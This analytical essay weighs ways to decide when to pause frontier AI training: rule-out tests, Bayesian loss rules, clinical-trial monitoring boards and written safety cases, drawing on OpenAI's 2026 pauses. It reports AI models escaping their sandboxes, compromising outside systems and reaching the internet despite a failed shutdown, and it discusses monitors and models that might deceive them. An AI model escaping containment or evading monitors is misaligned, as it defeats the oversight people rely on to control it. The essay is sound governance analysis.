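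This safeguard played no part in the main experiment, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch checked it separately on synthetic data. The safeguard does nothing for a model whose estimated rate is 2%, although a 2% success rate at a serious cyberattack could matter a great deal. In a separate simulation of the statistical model behind optstop, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A developer could use optstop to save money on ordinary benchmarks, but an all-clear should rest on an exact test against the threshold.

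### Repeated looks cause the opposite problem

Each extra look adds to the chance of a false alarm under the usual null hypothesis, but under the rule-out standard, extra looks don't increase the chance of missing a crossing at any given look. A model that has crossed the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing the current look, whether it is the first or the fiftieth. If each look uses fresh tasks, the model's chance of passing two in a row is at most 0.25%. However, a model that crosses just after one look can train undetected until the next.

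False alarms accumulate instead, because a safe model has to pass at every look. On the test of 100 tasks with a threshold of 20%, the developer may continue only after a score of 13 or lower. The table shows how this rule affects models that stay below the threshold, assuming each look uses fresh tasks.

| True pass rate | Chance of passing one look | At least one false alarm in 5 looks | At least one false alarm in 10 looks |
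|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 8% | 97% | 13% | 25% |
| 10% | 88% | 48% | 73% |
| 15% | 35% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

The standard is easy to meet for a model far below the threshold and nearly impossible for one close to it. In practice, this lowers the threshold. A model whose pass rate rises slowly has an even chance of failing a look once that rate reaches about 14%. With the usual null hypothesis and an alarm score of 28, it would not have an even chance of setting off the alarm until its pass rate reached about 28%.

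A developer can reduce these false alarms without weakening the protection by running more tasks. With roughly 230 tasks at each look instead of 100, a model that stays at 10% would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm over ten looks, down from 73%. A spending function would not help, because it limits a different error from the false alarms that accumulate over repeated looks.

If testers reuse their tasks, false alarms build up more slowly, but repeated looks provide less protection. The 5% limit still holds for any one look, but if the tasks happen to be too hard for the model, it will be cleared repeatedly. Being cleared at several looks is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it would be with fresh tasks.

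Repeated testing becomes a problem again when a model has failed and the developer wants to resume training. Suppose the paused checkpoint is exactly at the threshold, and the developer retests it on 100 fresh tasks at a time until it scores 13 or lower. Each retest has a 4.7% chance of giving an all-clear by luck, and ten retests have a 38% chance of giving at least one. Because the checkpoint is frozen during the pause, the developer should pool all its results and use a spending function or an e-process to decide when they justify an all-clear. The rule-out standard therefore needs a correction for the tests that end a pause, though not for those that let training continue.

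### OpenAI's pauses from July to September 2026

OpenAI has come closest to applying the standard during training, though only one of its pauses in 2026 began when it could not rule out a capability. The first interruption of the year did not affect training. According to *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the company stopped internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got round the limits of its test environment. It restored access some weeks later under new monitoring, and disclosed the episode on 20 July.

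A day later OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident. Models taking an internal cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. OpenAI immediately paused research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The containment failure prompted these pauses, rather than a capability test result.

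The second trigger was a test result. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the July incident. It based this conclusion on internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert judgement. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools.

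On 18 August OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller training continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, but in its own statement that day OpenAI said only that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

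On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on a benchmark for developing attacks from known flaws, then done well on a newer set of tests, built because the first might have leaked into its training data. In expert-led assessments, it had also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI did not call a new halt, because it judged the safeguards it had built in August sufficient.

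### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

In August OpenAI also adopted a rule-out standard for the behaviour of models in training. Automated monitors check every step of a run and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine the model's actions and reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The null hypothesis is that the alert is true, so the teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that it is false.

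A time limit prevents staff from extending an investigation indefinitely, which a significance level does not. It also penalizes slow work, since every alert that staff fail to clear in time stops a run. The disruption is tolerable because each pause affects one activity and can end as soon as staff find the explanation. But OpenAI has not published a standard for what counts as conclusive, so outsiders can't estimate how many true alerts staff might wrongly dismiss. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches.

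The next incident showed that the rule depends on someone or something carrying it out. On 20 September a model in training, which was supposed to work offline, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. If staff had followed the 30-minute rule, they would have ended the run about 45 minutes after the breach unless they had shown that the alert was false.

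OpenAI stopped the affected run and went much further than it had in August. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company paused all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for others. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its improved controls on 18 August. The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the stronger containment that followed, including offline training environments whose boundaries the company tested with its strongest models.

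This pause, like the one in July, followed a breach and was unrelated to a capability threshold. But OpenAI had to show that the gap was closed before it could resume, so the burden of proof was on the claim that resuming was safe. The written safety arguments OpenAI proposed a week into the pause would make this burden permanent.

### How much the Astra case proves

The Astra case is good evidence that a developer can act because it has failed to rule out danger. OpenAI imposed stricter controls 25 days before it announced that the threshold had been met. If it had waited to find that the threshold had been met, some work on Astra would have continued under weaker controls for most of August.

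The case is very weak evidence of how often the standard raises false alarms, because it produced only one alarm, which turned out to be correct. By the same exact arithmetic, one correct alarm out of one is consistent at 95% confidence with only 5% of the standard's alarms being correct. OpenAI also did not publish a threshold as a success rate, a number of trials or an error rate for Astra. "Cannot rule out" was an expert judgement based partly on test results, and nobody outside the company can say how low Astra would have had to score to get an all-clear.

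It is also hard to say how much of the August delay the standard caused. OpenAI cited both the July incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and many of the security improvements addressed both. A test for Critical capability in Astra would not have prevented the July incident, which involved other models.

The weakest part of the case is how the pause ended. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post written before the large run restarted, calls OpenAI's condition for resuming development circular. It says that OpenAI's framework lets development resume once the company has specified controls that would meet a Critical standard, but that nobody has published this standard. The post also criticises OpenAI's evidence for ending the earlier pause, which came from replaying "a small set" of past cases under the new monitoring. If that set contained 20 cases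 and the monitoring missed nothing serious, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14%.

The post argues that safety frameworks include many capability levels that should trigger action but hardly any conditions for resuming. It mentions a proposal by Alaga and Schuett that sets a higher bar for resuming than for pausing, although this too leaves open what counts as adequate for each capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun to revise its rules. Written conditions for ending a pause would be the most useful addition, because a strict rule for starting one achieves little if the developer can decide privately when it has done enough to resume.

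### Does the standard stop too much?

Critics can argue that a consistent rule-out standard would soon halt all frontier training. A model has to be well below the danger threshold to get an all-clear with any regularity, and each generation is closer to that threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates arguments that a model lacks dangerous abilities as potentially strong but unlikely to last, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of those abilities. AISI likewise holds that confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. A model that has crossed the threshold should not get an all-clear, however many trials are run.

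*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) takes this objection further, arguing that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. The exact test puts an upper bound on how often the model succeeds under the test's conditions, but someone with better prompts or tools may get it to do more. If so, developers could never meet a literal demand to rule out danger, and would have to settle for ruling it out under a stated level of effort.

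Competition adds to the drawbacks of pausing. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes the company as saying that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

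Defenders of the standard reply that a pause does not have to stop all work or last long. In August OpenAI halted only the work on Astra that lacked the new controls, and continued smaller runs while it held back the largest one. The full stop in September lasted 11 days. If developers who cannot rule out danger only have to work under stronger safeguards, the standard will not end frontier training even when every new model fails the test.

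A partial pause answers the complaint about cost well, but it makes safety depend much more on the safeguards and less on the capability test. It protects the public only if the controls on the remaining work are effective, and a model got past OpenAI's new controls within five weeks of the August announcement. It also brings the two companies' positions closer than their public disagreement suggests. Both allow training to continue behind adequate safeguards, and they differ mainly on whether to stop while the safeguards are in doubt.

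A developer can also use both null hypotheses together. On the 100-task test, it could continue as normal after a score of 13 or lower, allow work only under the stronger controls after a score from 14 to 27, and stop the run at 28 or more. At any one look, a model at the threshold would have less than a 5% chance of avoiding the stronger controls and a 3.4% chance of causing a full stop. A model at 10% would still have a 73% chance of at least one false alarm over ten looks, but almost all of those alarms would lead to stricter controls without stopping the run. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the controls slow the work and how much harm they prevent.

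## The case for weighing the cost of a pause against the cost of a miss

If a developer knew how much harm a needless pause and a missed crossing would each do, it could calculate its trigger directly from those two figures. Decision theory takes this approach and defines the best rule as the one with the smallest expected loss. Error rates matter only because they affect that loss, so a 5% chance of a false alarm may be too high when a pause would be ruinous and the danger is slight, and needlessly strict when a pause would do little harm and the danger is grave.

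### The rule for a single look

Let C be the cost of a needless pause and L the loss from continuing to train a model that has crossed the threshold. Let q be the probability, given the test results, that the model has crossed. A pause is needless with probability 1 − q, so its expected loss is (1 − q)C. Continuing has an expected loss of qL. The developer should pause when qL is greater than (1 − q)C, which means when

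q > C/(C + L)

Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, derive the same cutoff for ending a drug trial. Only the ratio of the two losses matters. If they are equal, the developer pauses when a crossing is more likely than not. If L is 50 times C, the cutoff is 1/51, or 1.96%. (This assumes that a justified pause costs nothing. If it also costs C, the cutoff is C/L, or 2%.)

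The developer calculates the probability q with Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, its pre-test probability of a crossing, and converts that to odds. It then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, the same measure of evidence that Wald's test uses.

Suppose that a model which has crossed succeeds on 10% of tasks, one that has not succeeds on 5%, and the prior is 5%. The prior odds are 1 to 19, or 0.0526. If the model succeeds on six of 100 tasks, the likelihood ratio is

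(0.10/0.05)⁶ × (0.90/0.95)⁹⁴ = 0.397

The odds fall to 0.0209, which is a probability of 2.05%, so the developer pauses. With five successes the probability is about 1.0%, so the developer continues training.

Six successes are evidence against a crossing, since they lower its probability from 5% to about 2%. They still lead to a pause because the prior was above the cutoff and 2% is too. This developer should therefore pause before running any test, and continue only if the results bring the probability below the cutoff. Expected loss can thus assign the burden of proof the same way the rule-out standard does, but only if the prior and the losses justify it.

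The test has a 38% chance of pausing a safe model and a 6% chance of missing a model at 10%. It is still worth running because it cuts the expected loss from 0.95C for an automatic pause to 0.51C.

The table shows how much the trigger changes under other assumptions. Each cell gives the lowest number of successes in 100 tasks that leads to a pause.

| Loss from a miss, as a multiple of C | Cutoff for q | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 20% |
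|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 2 | 0 |

In the last cell, the developer should pause even if the model fails every task, because 100 tasks are too few to overcome the prior. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses the same rule to calculate how many trials without a harmful output a regulator needs. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs 915 such trials to favour a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the regulator needs about 92,000.

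### The losses hidden in an error rate

Choosing an error rate doesn't avoid these judgements. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) calls the standard calculation of a trial's size "a goal function in disguise". With a 5% false positive rate and 90% power, the usual formula gives a sample size of 857 to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. A Bayesian who gives both hypotheses equal odds, thinks both errors equally bad and wants to be right 92.8% of the time will also choose 857. The two methods agree for any other effect size too.

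The same translation works for the 100-task test, where a conventional test at the 5% level would trigger a pause at ten successes. With a prior of 5%, ten is the best trigger only if a missed crossing is between 2.4 and 5.1 times as bad as a needless pause. Few people who fear a catastrophe would accept a ratio that low if it were stated explicitly.

### Whether to test again

The single-look rule assumes that the developer must decide now, but often it could run more tasks first. Backward induction finds the best plan by starting at the last possible look, where the single-look rule applies, and working back. At each earlier look the smallest achievable expected loss is

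V(q) = min[(1 − q)C, qL, d + E V(q′)]

The three terms are the losses from pausing, continuing, and testing again. Here d is the cost of another test, q′ is the probability of a crossing, updated after that test, and E V(q′) is the average loss remaining after the test.

Suppose the developer can run one more batch of 100 tasks on the same frozen checkpoint, and that the loss from holding the run for this long is 5% of the loss from a full pause. After both batches, the developer should pause if the checkpoint has succeeded on 14 or more of the 200 tasks. The next table gives losses as multiples of C, with L still 50 times C and the prior still 5%.

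| Successes in the first 100 | Probability of a crossing | Loss if it decides now | Loss if it tests again | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.11 | 0.13 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.23 | 0.18 | Test again |
| 6 | 2.0% | 0.98 | 0.39 | Test again |
| 8 | 8.5% | 0.91 | 0.65 | Test again |
| 10 | 29% | 0.71 | 0.69 | Test again |
| 11 | 47% | 0.53 | 0.57 | Pause |

Waiting for more data is worth most near the cutoff, where either decision could easily be wrong. The option of a second batch lowers the overall expected loss from 0.51C to 0.31C, and the developer uses it 72% of the time.

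The calculation grows with the number of interim looks. *Bayesian adaptive decision-theoretic designs for multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials* describes a shortcut by Cheng and Shen that considers only the next stage. The trial stops when another stage would cost more than the loss it is expected to prevent. For trials with two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, Sokolova and colleagues carry out the full calculation exactly. Their optimal design needs 14 to 26 patients per group on average, compared with 42 to 100 for the alternatives, but it has substantially lower power. A rule that assigns a cost to every observation will accept more mistakes in order to use fewer observations. A developer that exaggerates the cost of testing would get a rule that stops testing too soon.

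The model may also cross the threshold between looks during a training run. If the chance of this in each interval is h, the probability that the model has crossed by the start of the next look is q + (1 − q)h. With h at 1%, the developer that continued after five successes would start the next look at 1.97%, just above the cutoff, so the earlier result would no longer justify continuing even before anyone ran another task.

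This also removes the main weakness of an ordinary e-process, which is slow to detect a crossing after a long safe record. The developer starts each look with a probability of at least h that a crossing has occurred, however reassuring the past results. The drawback is that someone has to estimate h.

### Trials that stop on a probability

Cancer researchers have used Bayesian stopping rules for decades. *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Phase IIB Clinical Trials* (Thall and Simon, 1994) set out the basic method for small trials used to decide whether to test a new treatment in a large one. Investigators update the probability that the treatment beats the standard one as results arrive, and stop the trial when that probability is high or low enough. This method monitored only whether patients responded, and *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring Designs for Single-Arm Clinical Trials with Multiple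 Outcomes* (Thall, Simon and Estey, 1995) extended it to toxicity and other harms.

One of their designs was for a trial of up to 75 bone marrow transplants. The treatment was meant to prevent a disease in which the donor's cells attack the patient, but it might also make more patients reject the transplant. About 20% of patients rejected it under the standard treatment. The first version of the rule stopped the trial if there was at least an 80% probability that the new treatment's rejection rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the standard rate. Simulations showed that if the true rate rose to 30%, the trial would stop early only 37% of the time, even counting stops for lack of benefit. The clinician thought this was too low. Reducing the margin to 5 points raised the figure to 68%, and half of those simulated trials ended by the 33rd patient. If the treatment worked and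 rejection stayed at 20%, the trial would still stop early 20% of the time.

*PIONEER-Panc*, a trial of treatments for pancreatic cancer, has a simpler rule. The prior for the rate of serious side effects has a mean of 30% and carries as much weight as data from two patients. The investigators drop a treatment if the probability that its rate exceeds 30% is above 80%. The threshold is 5 patients with serious side effects out of 10, 8 out of 20 or 12 out of 30, so staff can apply the rule without Bayesian arithmetic.

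An 80% cutoff is much more permissive than one of 2%. In the single-look formula, it would mean that a needless stop was four times as bad as a missed danger. The cutoff can be this high partly because investigators check the data again after a few more patients, so continuing risks only the harm done before the next look. Thall and colleagues also don't derive the cutoff from a loss function, because losses are hard to quantify. They adjust it until simulated trials stop about as often as the clinicians want.

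Stallard, Thall and Whitehead (1999), in *Decision Theoretic Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials with Multiple Outcomes*, used backward induction with explicit values. In their example for a bone marrow cancer, complete remission was worth +1, death from the treatment −1 and any other outcome 0. The method also needed a cost per patient and a number of future patients who would benefit. Clinicians find these hard to supply, so Stallard and colleagues searched for values that gave acceptable error rates and settled on 20,000 future patients for one design. This reverses the theory, in which the losses should determine the error rates. The trial never took place, for administrative reasons.

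The medical precedent is therefore strong for stopping on a probability and weak for deriving the cutoff from losses.

### Whether earlier looks should count

Suppose two testers each report six successes in 100 tasks. One looked at the results only at the end, while the other checked after every task and could have stopped at any time. According to the likelihood principle, they have the same evidence, because the likelihood ratio is 0.397 in both cases and results that might have occurred but didn't are irrelevant. In the words of a 1963 paper that Zhou and Ji cite, people may collect data "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience".

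Frequentists object that repeated looks at the data raise the false positive rate of a Bayesian rule too. In Zhou and Ji's example, investigators look at the data 1,000 times and stop if the probability that a drug works exceeds 95%. If the drug does nothing, they will still declare success 39% of the time. Bayesians reply that nobody running the trial knows the drug does nothing. They also point out that investigators can't expect more data to push the probability in a chosen direction. If it is 94% now, its average value after the next patient is still 94%.

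The example of the paused developer supports part of each side's argument. Suppose the developer tests one task at a time, without limit, and clears the model once the probability of a crossing falls below 1.96%. It will always clear a safe model eventually. It will also clear a model with a true rate of 10% about 37% of the time, compared with 6% on a single 100-task test. Yet the probability is still accurate, because if 5% of such models have really crossed, just under 2% of the cleared ones have.

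This procedure is still bad by Bayesian standards. Its expected loss is about 0.93C, hardly better than that of an automatic pause, because the developer stops testing when another test would be most valuable. A developer using backward induction would continue testing at that point.

Open-ended testing also depends much more on the prior than the single test does. If 20% of models have crossed the threshold, instead of the assumed 5%, about 8.5% of those cleared by open-ended testing are dangerous, compared with 2.3% of those cleared by the single test. This seems the best frequentist reply, since it shows that repeated looks can cause harm when the prior is wrong, even if they cause none when it is right.

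Zhou and Ji conclude that the likelihood principle should not count for or against either the Bayesian or the frequentist school, because it gives little guidance on how well a whole procedure performs. Even a Bayesian has to consider future tests, because the same six successes lead to a pause if no more tests are possible and to another test if they are. The practical compromise is to derive a rule from probabilities and then estimate its error rates by simulation. Sambucini (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials*, notes that regulators already require Bayesian designs to meet targets for frequentist error rates.

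### What is known about the costs

The best public figure is the 20% overhead that OpenAI announced for its monitoring in August 2026, though the overhead varies widely between workloads. The 20% is a share of the compute used for the monitored inference (running a model, as opposed to updating it), not of all the company's computing. If half of OpenAI's compute went on monitored inference, the overhead would be 10% of the total, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not say what share it monitors.

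The same announcement said that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving an amount. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost of its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, of holding back its largest run, or of releasing models later. So outsiders can't calculate C, even for the pauses they know about.

The cost of testing is easier to estimate. Pilditch notes that a single task in some tests of AI agents uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, so 100 such tasks would cost tens of thousands of dollars. That is probably far less than 5% of the cost of pausing a frontier run, although holding the run during the test would add to the cost of testing. Unless that delay is expensive, a developer near its cutoff should nearly always test more before deciding whether to pause.

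Nobody has measured L, and estimates of how much a pause would reduce it rest on judgement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a pause in which capabilities stop advancing while safety research continues. Its 40% target for the pause's risk comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper describes its calibrations as illustrative.

A pause may also fail to prevent the loss. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a useful pause as one that begins before the risk passes a set ceiling, lasts long enough to protect later development, and ends before the developer loses its lead. Some pauses start too early, because safety research is not yet productive and its results fade before the most capable models arrive. L in the rule should therefore include only the loss a pause would avert. If a pause averts half the loss, the cutoff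 in the example rises from 2.0% to 3.8%, and the trigger rises from six successes to seven.

### Prices, priors and other people's losses

The rule needs only the ratio of the loss from a miss to the loss from a pause. Any other trigger implies such a ratio, so people who object to putting a price on a catastrophe can't avoid the comparison by declining to state it. They are right, though, that the rule breaks down for extreme values. With a prior of 5%, any ratio above about 4,200 means pausing whatever happens on the 100-task test, and an infinite loss would rule out training altogether. The method is most useful when reasonable people's ratios lead to the same decision. In the example, training should continue after two successes at any ratio up to 950, and it should pause after 12 even if the two losses are equal.

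A developer that sets its own prior could easily weaken the rule by claiming 0.1% instead of 5%, which would raise its trigger from six successes to 12. Thall (2025), in *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, gives an extreme medical case. An investigator whose prior puts the response rate at 80%, with as much weight as data from 100 patients, would still expect a 67% response rate after none of 20 patients responded. Thall recommends priors weak enough for the data to dominate. That is impossible in the training example, because the prior is the probability of a crossing and always counts in full.

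Large companies can sometimes base a prior on experience. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Amazon that uses past experiments to model each new test of a website feature and decide when to end it. Such online companies run tens of thousands of experiments a year, most of them low in risk. An AI developer has only a few frontier runs to learn from, and the next model differs from all of them. The developer could at least fix its prior in writing before the run and publish the likelihood ratio after each test, so that outsiders could apply their own priors.

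The most serious objection is that the developer bears the cost of a pause while other people bear most of the harm from a missed crossing. Suppose the true ratio is 50, but only a tenth of the harm falls on the developer. Its private ratio is then 5, and it would wait for ten successes instead of six. A model with a true rate of 10% would then fail to trigger a pause 45% of the time instead of 6%. The developer could apply the rule correctly and still choose the same trigger as the conventional 5% test. The formula can't correct this, so someone accountable for the public's losses as well as the developer's would have to set the ratio.

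## The case for judgement by a board or a written safety argument

Every rule described so far works only on evidence that somebody planned to collect. A spending function can use the score from a scheduled test, but not the discovery that a benchmark leaked, an expert's report that the model behaved oddly, or an escape from the test environment. Most of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed such escapes, for which no boundary existed. Supporters of judgement conclude that qualified people should consider everything known about a run and decide whether it continues, with statistical boundaries as non-binding guidance.

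Clinical trials support this view well. The boards of the two trials described earlier treated their boundaries as guidelines. CAST's board let the trial continue after a result crossed the harm boundary, and the hormone trial's board had participants warned before the results for any disease had crossed a boundary. A boundary usually covers one outcome, but a board can also ask whether the records are up to date, whether other outcomes show a similar effect, and whether another trial has changed the overall evidence.

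Judgement had a price in CAST. Waiting made the finding more credible, but patients took the drugs for seven more months.

### How a monitoring committee works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described the usual arrangement in its 2006 guidance and published a draft replacement in 2024. The trial's sponsor, normally a drug company or a public research agency, appoints a committee of doctors and at least one statistician. Members should have no financial stake in the result and no part in running the trial. Before their first look at the data, they agree on a charter that sets how often they meet, which stopping boundaries they use, who may attend meetings and how they pass on their advice.

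The committee first discusses enrolment and data quality with the sponsor in an open session. In the closed session, only the committee and the statistician who prepared the figures see the results for each treatment group. The sponsor stays out because someone who knew which treatment was ahead might alter the trial in response. The committee then recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, usually without revealing the results behind its advice. The sponsor makes the final decision, and the FDA advises sponsors to tell it about every committee recommendation that concerns safety.

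The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards, released a draft guideline called E20 for consultation in June 2025. It covers adaptive designs, which allow planned changes to a trial in response to interim results, the simplest being to stop early. Under the draft, sponsors would plan such changes in advance, limit the chance of wrong conclusions and keep interim results away from the people running the trial. Regulators therefore expect a trial to have both a rule, so that its error rates can be calculated, and a committee to judge whether the rule still fits the facts.

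AI developers have no comparable separation, since the staff who want a run to succeed usually see its scores first. Outside testers could keep a private set of tasks and tell the developer only whether to continue, but the developer has the model and can run its own tests. A committee for training runs would therefore have to rely more on its members' independence and less on secrecy. It would also need some power of its own. A drug company that ignored advice to stop would later have to explain itself to a regulator whose approval it needs, but an AI developer may never have to do so.

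### What developers have promised

The companies' first policies tied testing to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's first policy set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold increase in its 2024 policy.

Such schedules leave long gaps late in a run. If the last test comes at the end, the one before it comes after half of the compute under the doubling rule, a quarter under the fourfold rule and a sixth under the sixfold rule. A model could cross the threshold soon after that earlier test and train for most of the run before the next one.

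The non-profit evaluator METR reviewed three early policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically provided for tests during training and both before and after deployment. Later documents are less definite about when to test. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, risk assessment "may take place" at any stage, including development. Anthropic's 2026 policy relies on periodic risk reports. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 provides for regular "early warning" tests, with alert levels meant to leave time to act before the next round. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as dates, amounts of compute or stages of development.

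| Document | Tests during training | What leads to a pause | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Periodic risk reports | No unconditional commitment to pause since February 2026 | Company leadership |
| OpenAI's frameworks | Possible at any stage | Reaching the Critical level, until the company has specified safeguards | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Regular early-warning tests | An alert leads to a response plan, which need not include a pause | Internal governance bodies |
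| EU Code of Practice | Lighter tests at chosen trigger points | The developer judges the risk unacceptable | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office |

None of the four sets an acceptable rate of false alarms or missed crossings. OpenAI comes closest to a statistical procedure, because it fixes in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. When a model scores that high, OpenAI also considers expert attacks on the model, outside evaluations and doubts about the tests themselves before reaching what it calls "a holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule out a crossing.

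This flexibility lets a developer act on weak evidence, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the developer has broken the policy. If two managers saw the same results and one paused training while the other continued, an outsider would struggle to say which of them had broken it.

### Putting the argument in writing

A safety case is one way to make judgement more rigorous. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, so a developer would have to justify continuing a run as well as releasing its product.

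On 28 September 2026, during its longest full stop, OpenAI published guidelines along these lines for frontier reinforcement learning. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. The written case covers three layers of protection: training the model to behave well, containing it, and monitoring it. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply.

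Senior leaders then review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause all affected runs. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

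Each additional reviewer with a veto makes a pause more likely, just as each additional look at the data does. If each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a real flaw, and they judge independently, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time. If each has a 5% chance of blocking a safe run, at least one will do so 14% of the time. This bias towards pausing is sensible when a pause does less harm than missing a flaw. It is much weaker if the reviewers share the same information and incentives. All three work for the company, and one may run the department whose project is under review, which the charter of a trial committee would not allow.

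Someone also has to judge how strongly failures of the three layers are linked. Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of failing and harm occurs only if all three fail. The chance of harm is 0.1% if the failures are independent, but 10% if the same weakness causes all of them. A model skilled enough to break out of its containment may well be skilled enough to deceive its monitor too, so independence is a poor default assumption. Past runs with weaker models offer little guidance on how strong the link is.

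In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that people can make this judgement well enough. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers will fall back on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let work continue. Companies will then probably carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Complicated safety cases also make it easy for auditors to favour one company over another.

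Westover also argues that blocking a dangerous deployment comes too late, because thieves could already have stolen the model or the methods behind it. This criticism is weaker against OpenAI's guidelines, which apply before training continues, but the first criticism applies to them in full.

For now, Westover prefers blunt limits that require no verdict on any particular model, such as a ban on using a model for AI research until it is six months old. Anthropic has adopted a much milder limit of this type. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve later models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Westover thinks the ideal would be a competent body that judged at every moment how much AI research should go on, but nobody could agree on such a body or write it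 into law.

### A threshold met on expectation

Unlike a test, judgement can take into account what a company expects from future models. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is an example. The company meets it if AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows Anthropic's statements as it prepared to sell shares. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November 2026, it announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

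Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The company could not have reached the second statement by applying a boundary to a checkpoint's score. A developer that waits for observed results learns of an acceleration only after it has happened, so acting on a forecast can give it more time to respond.

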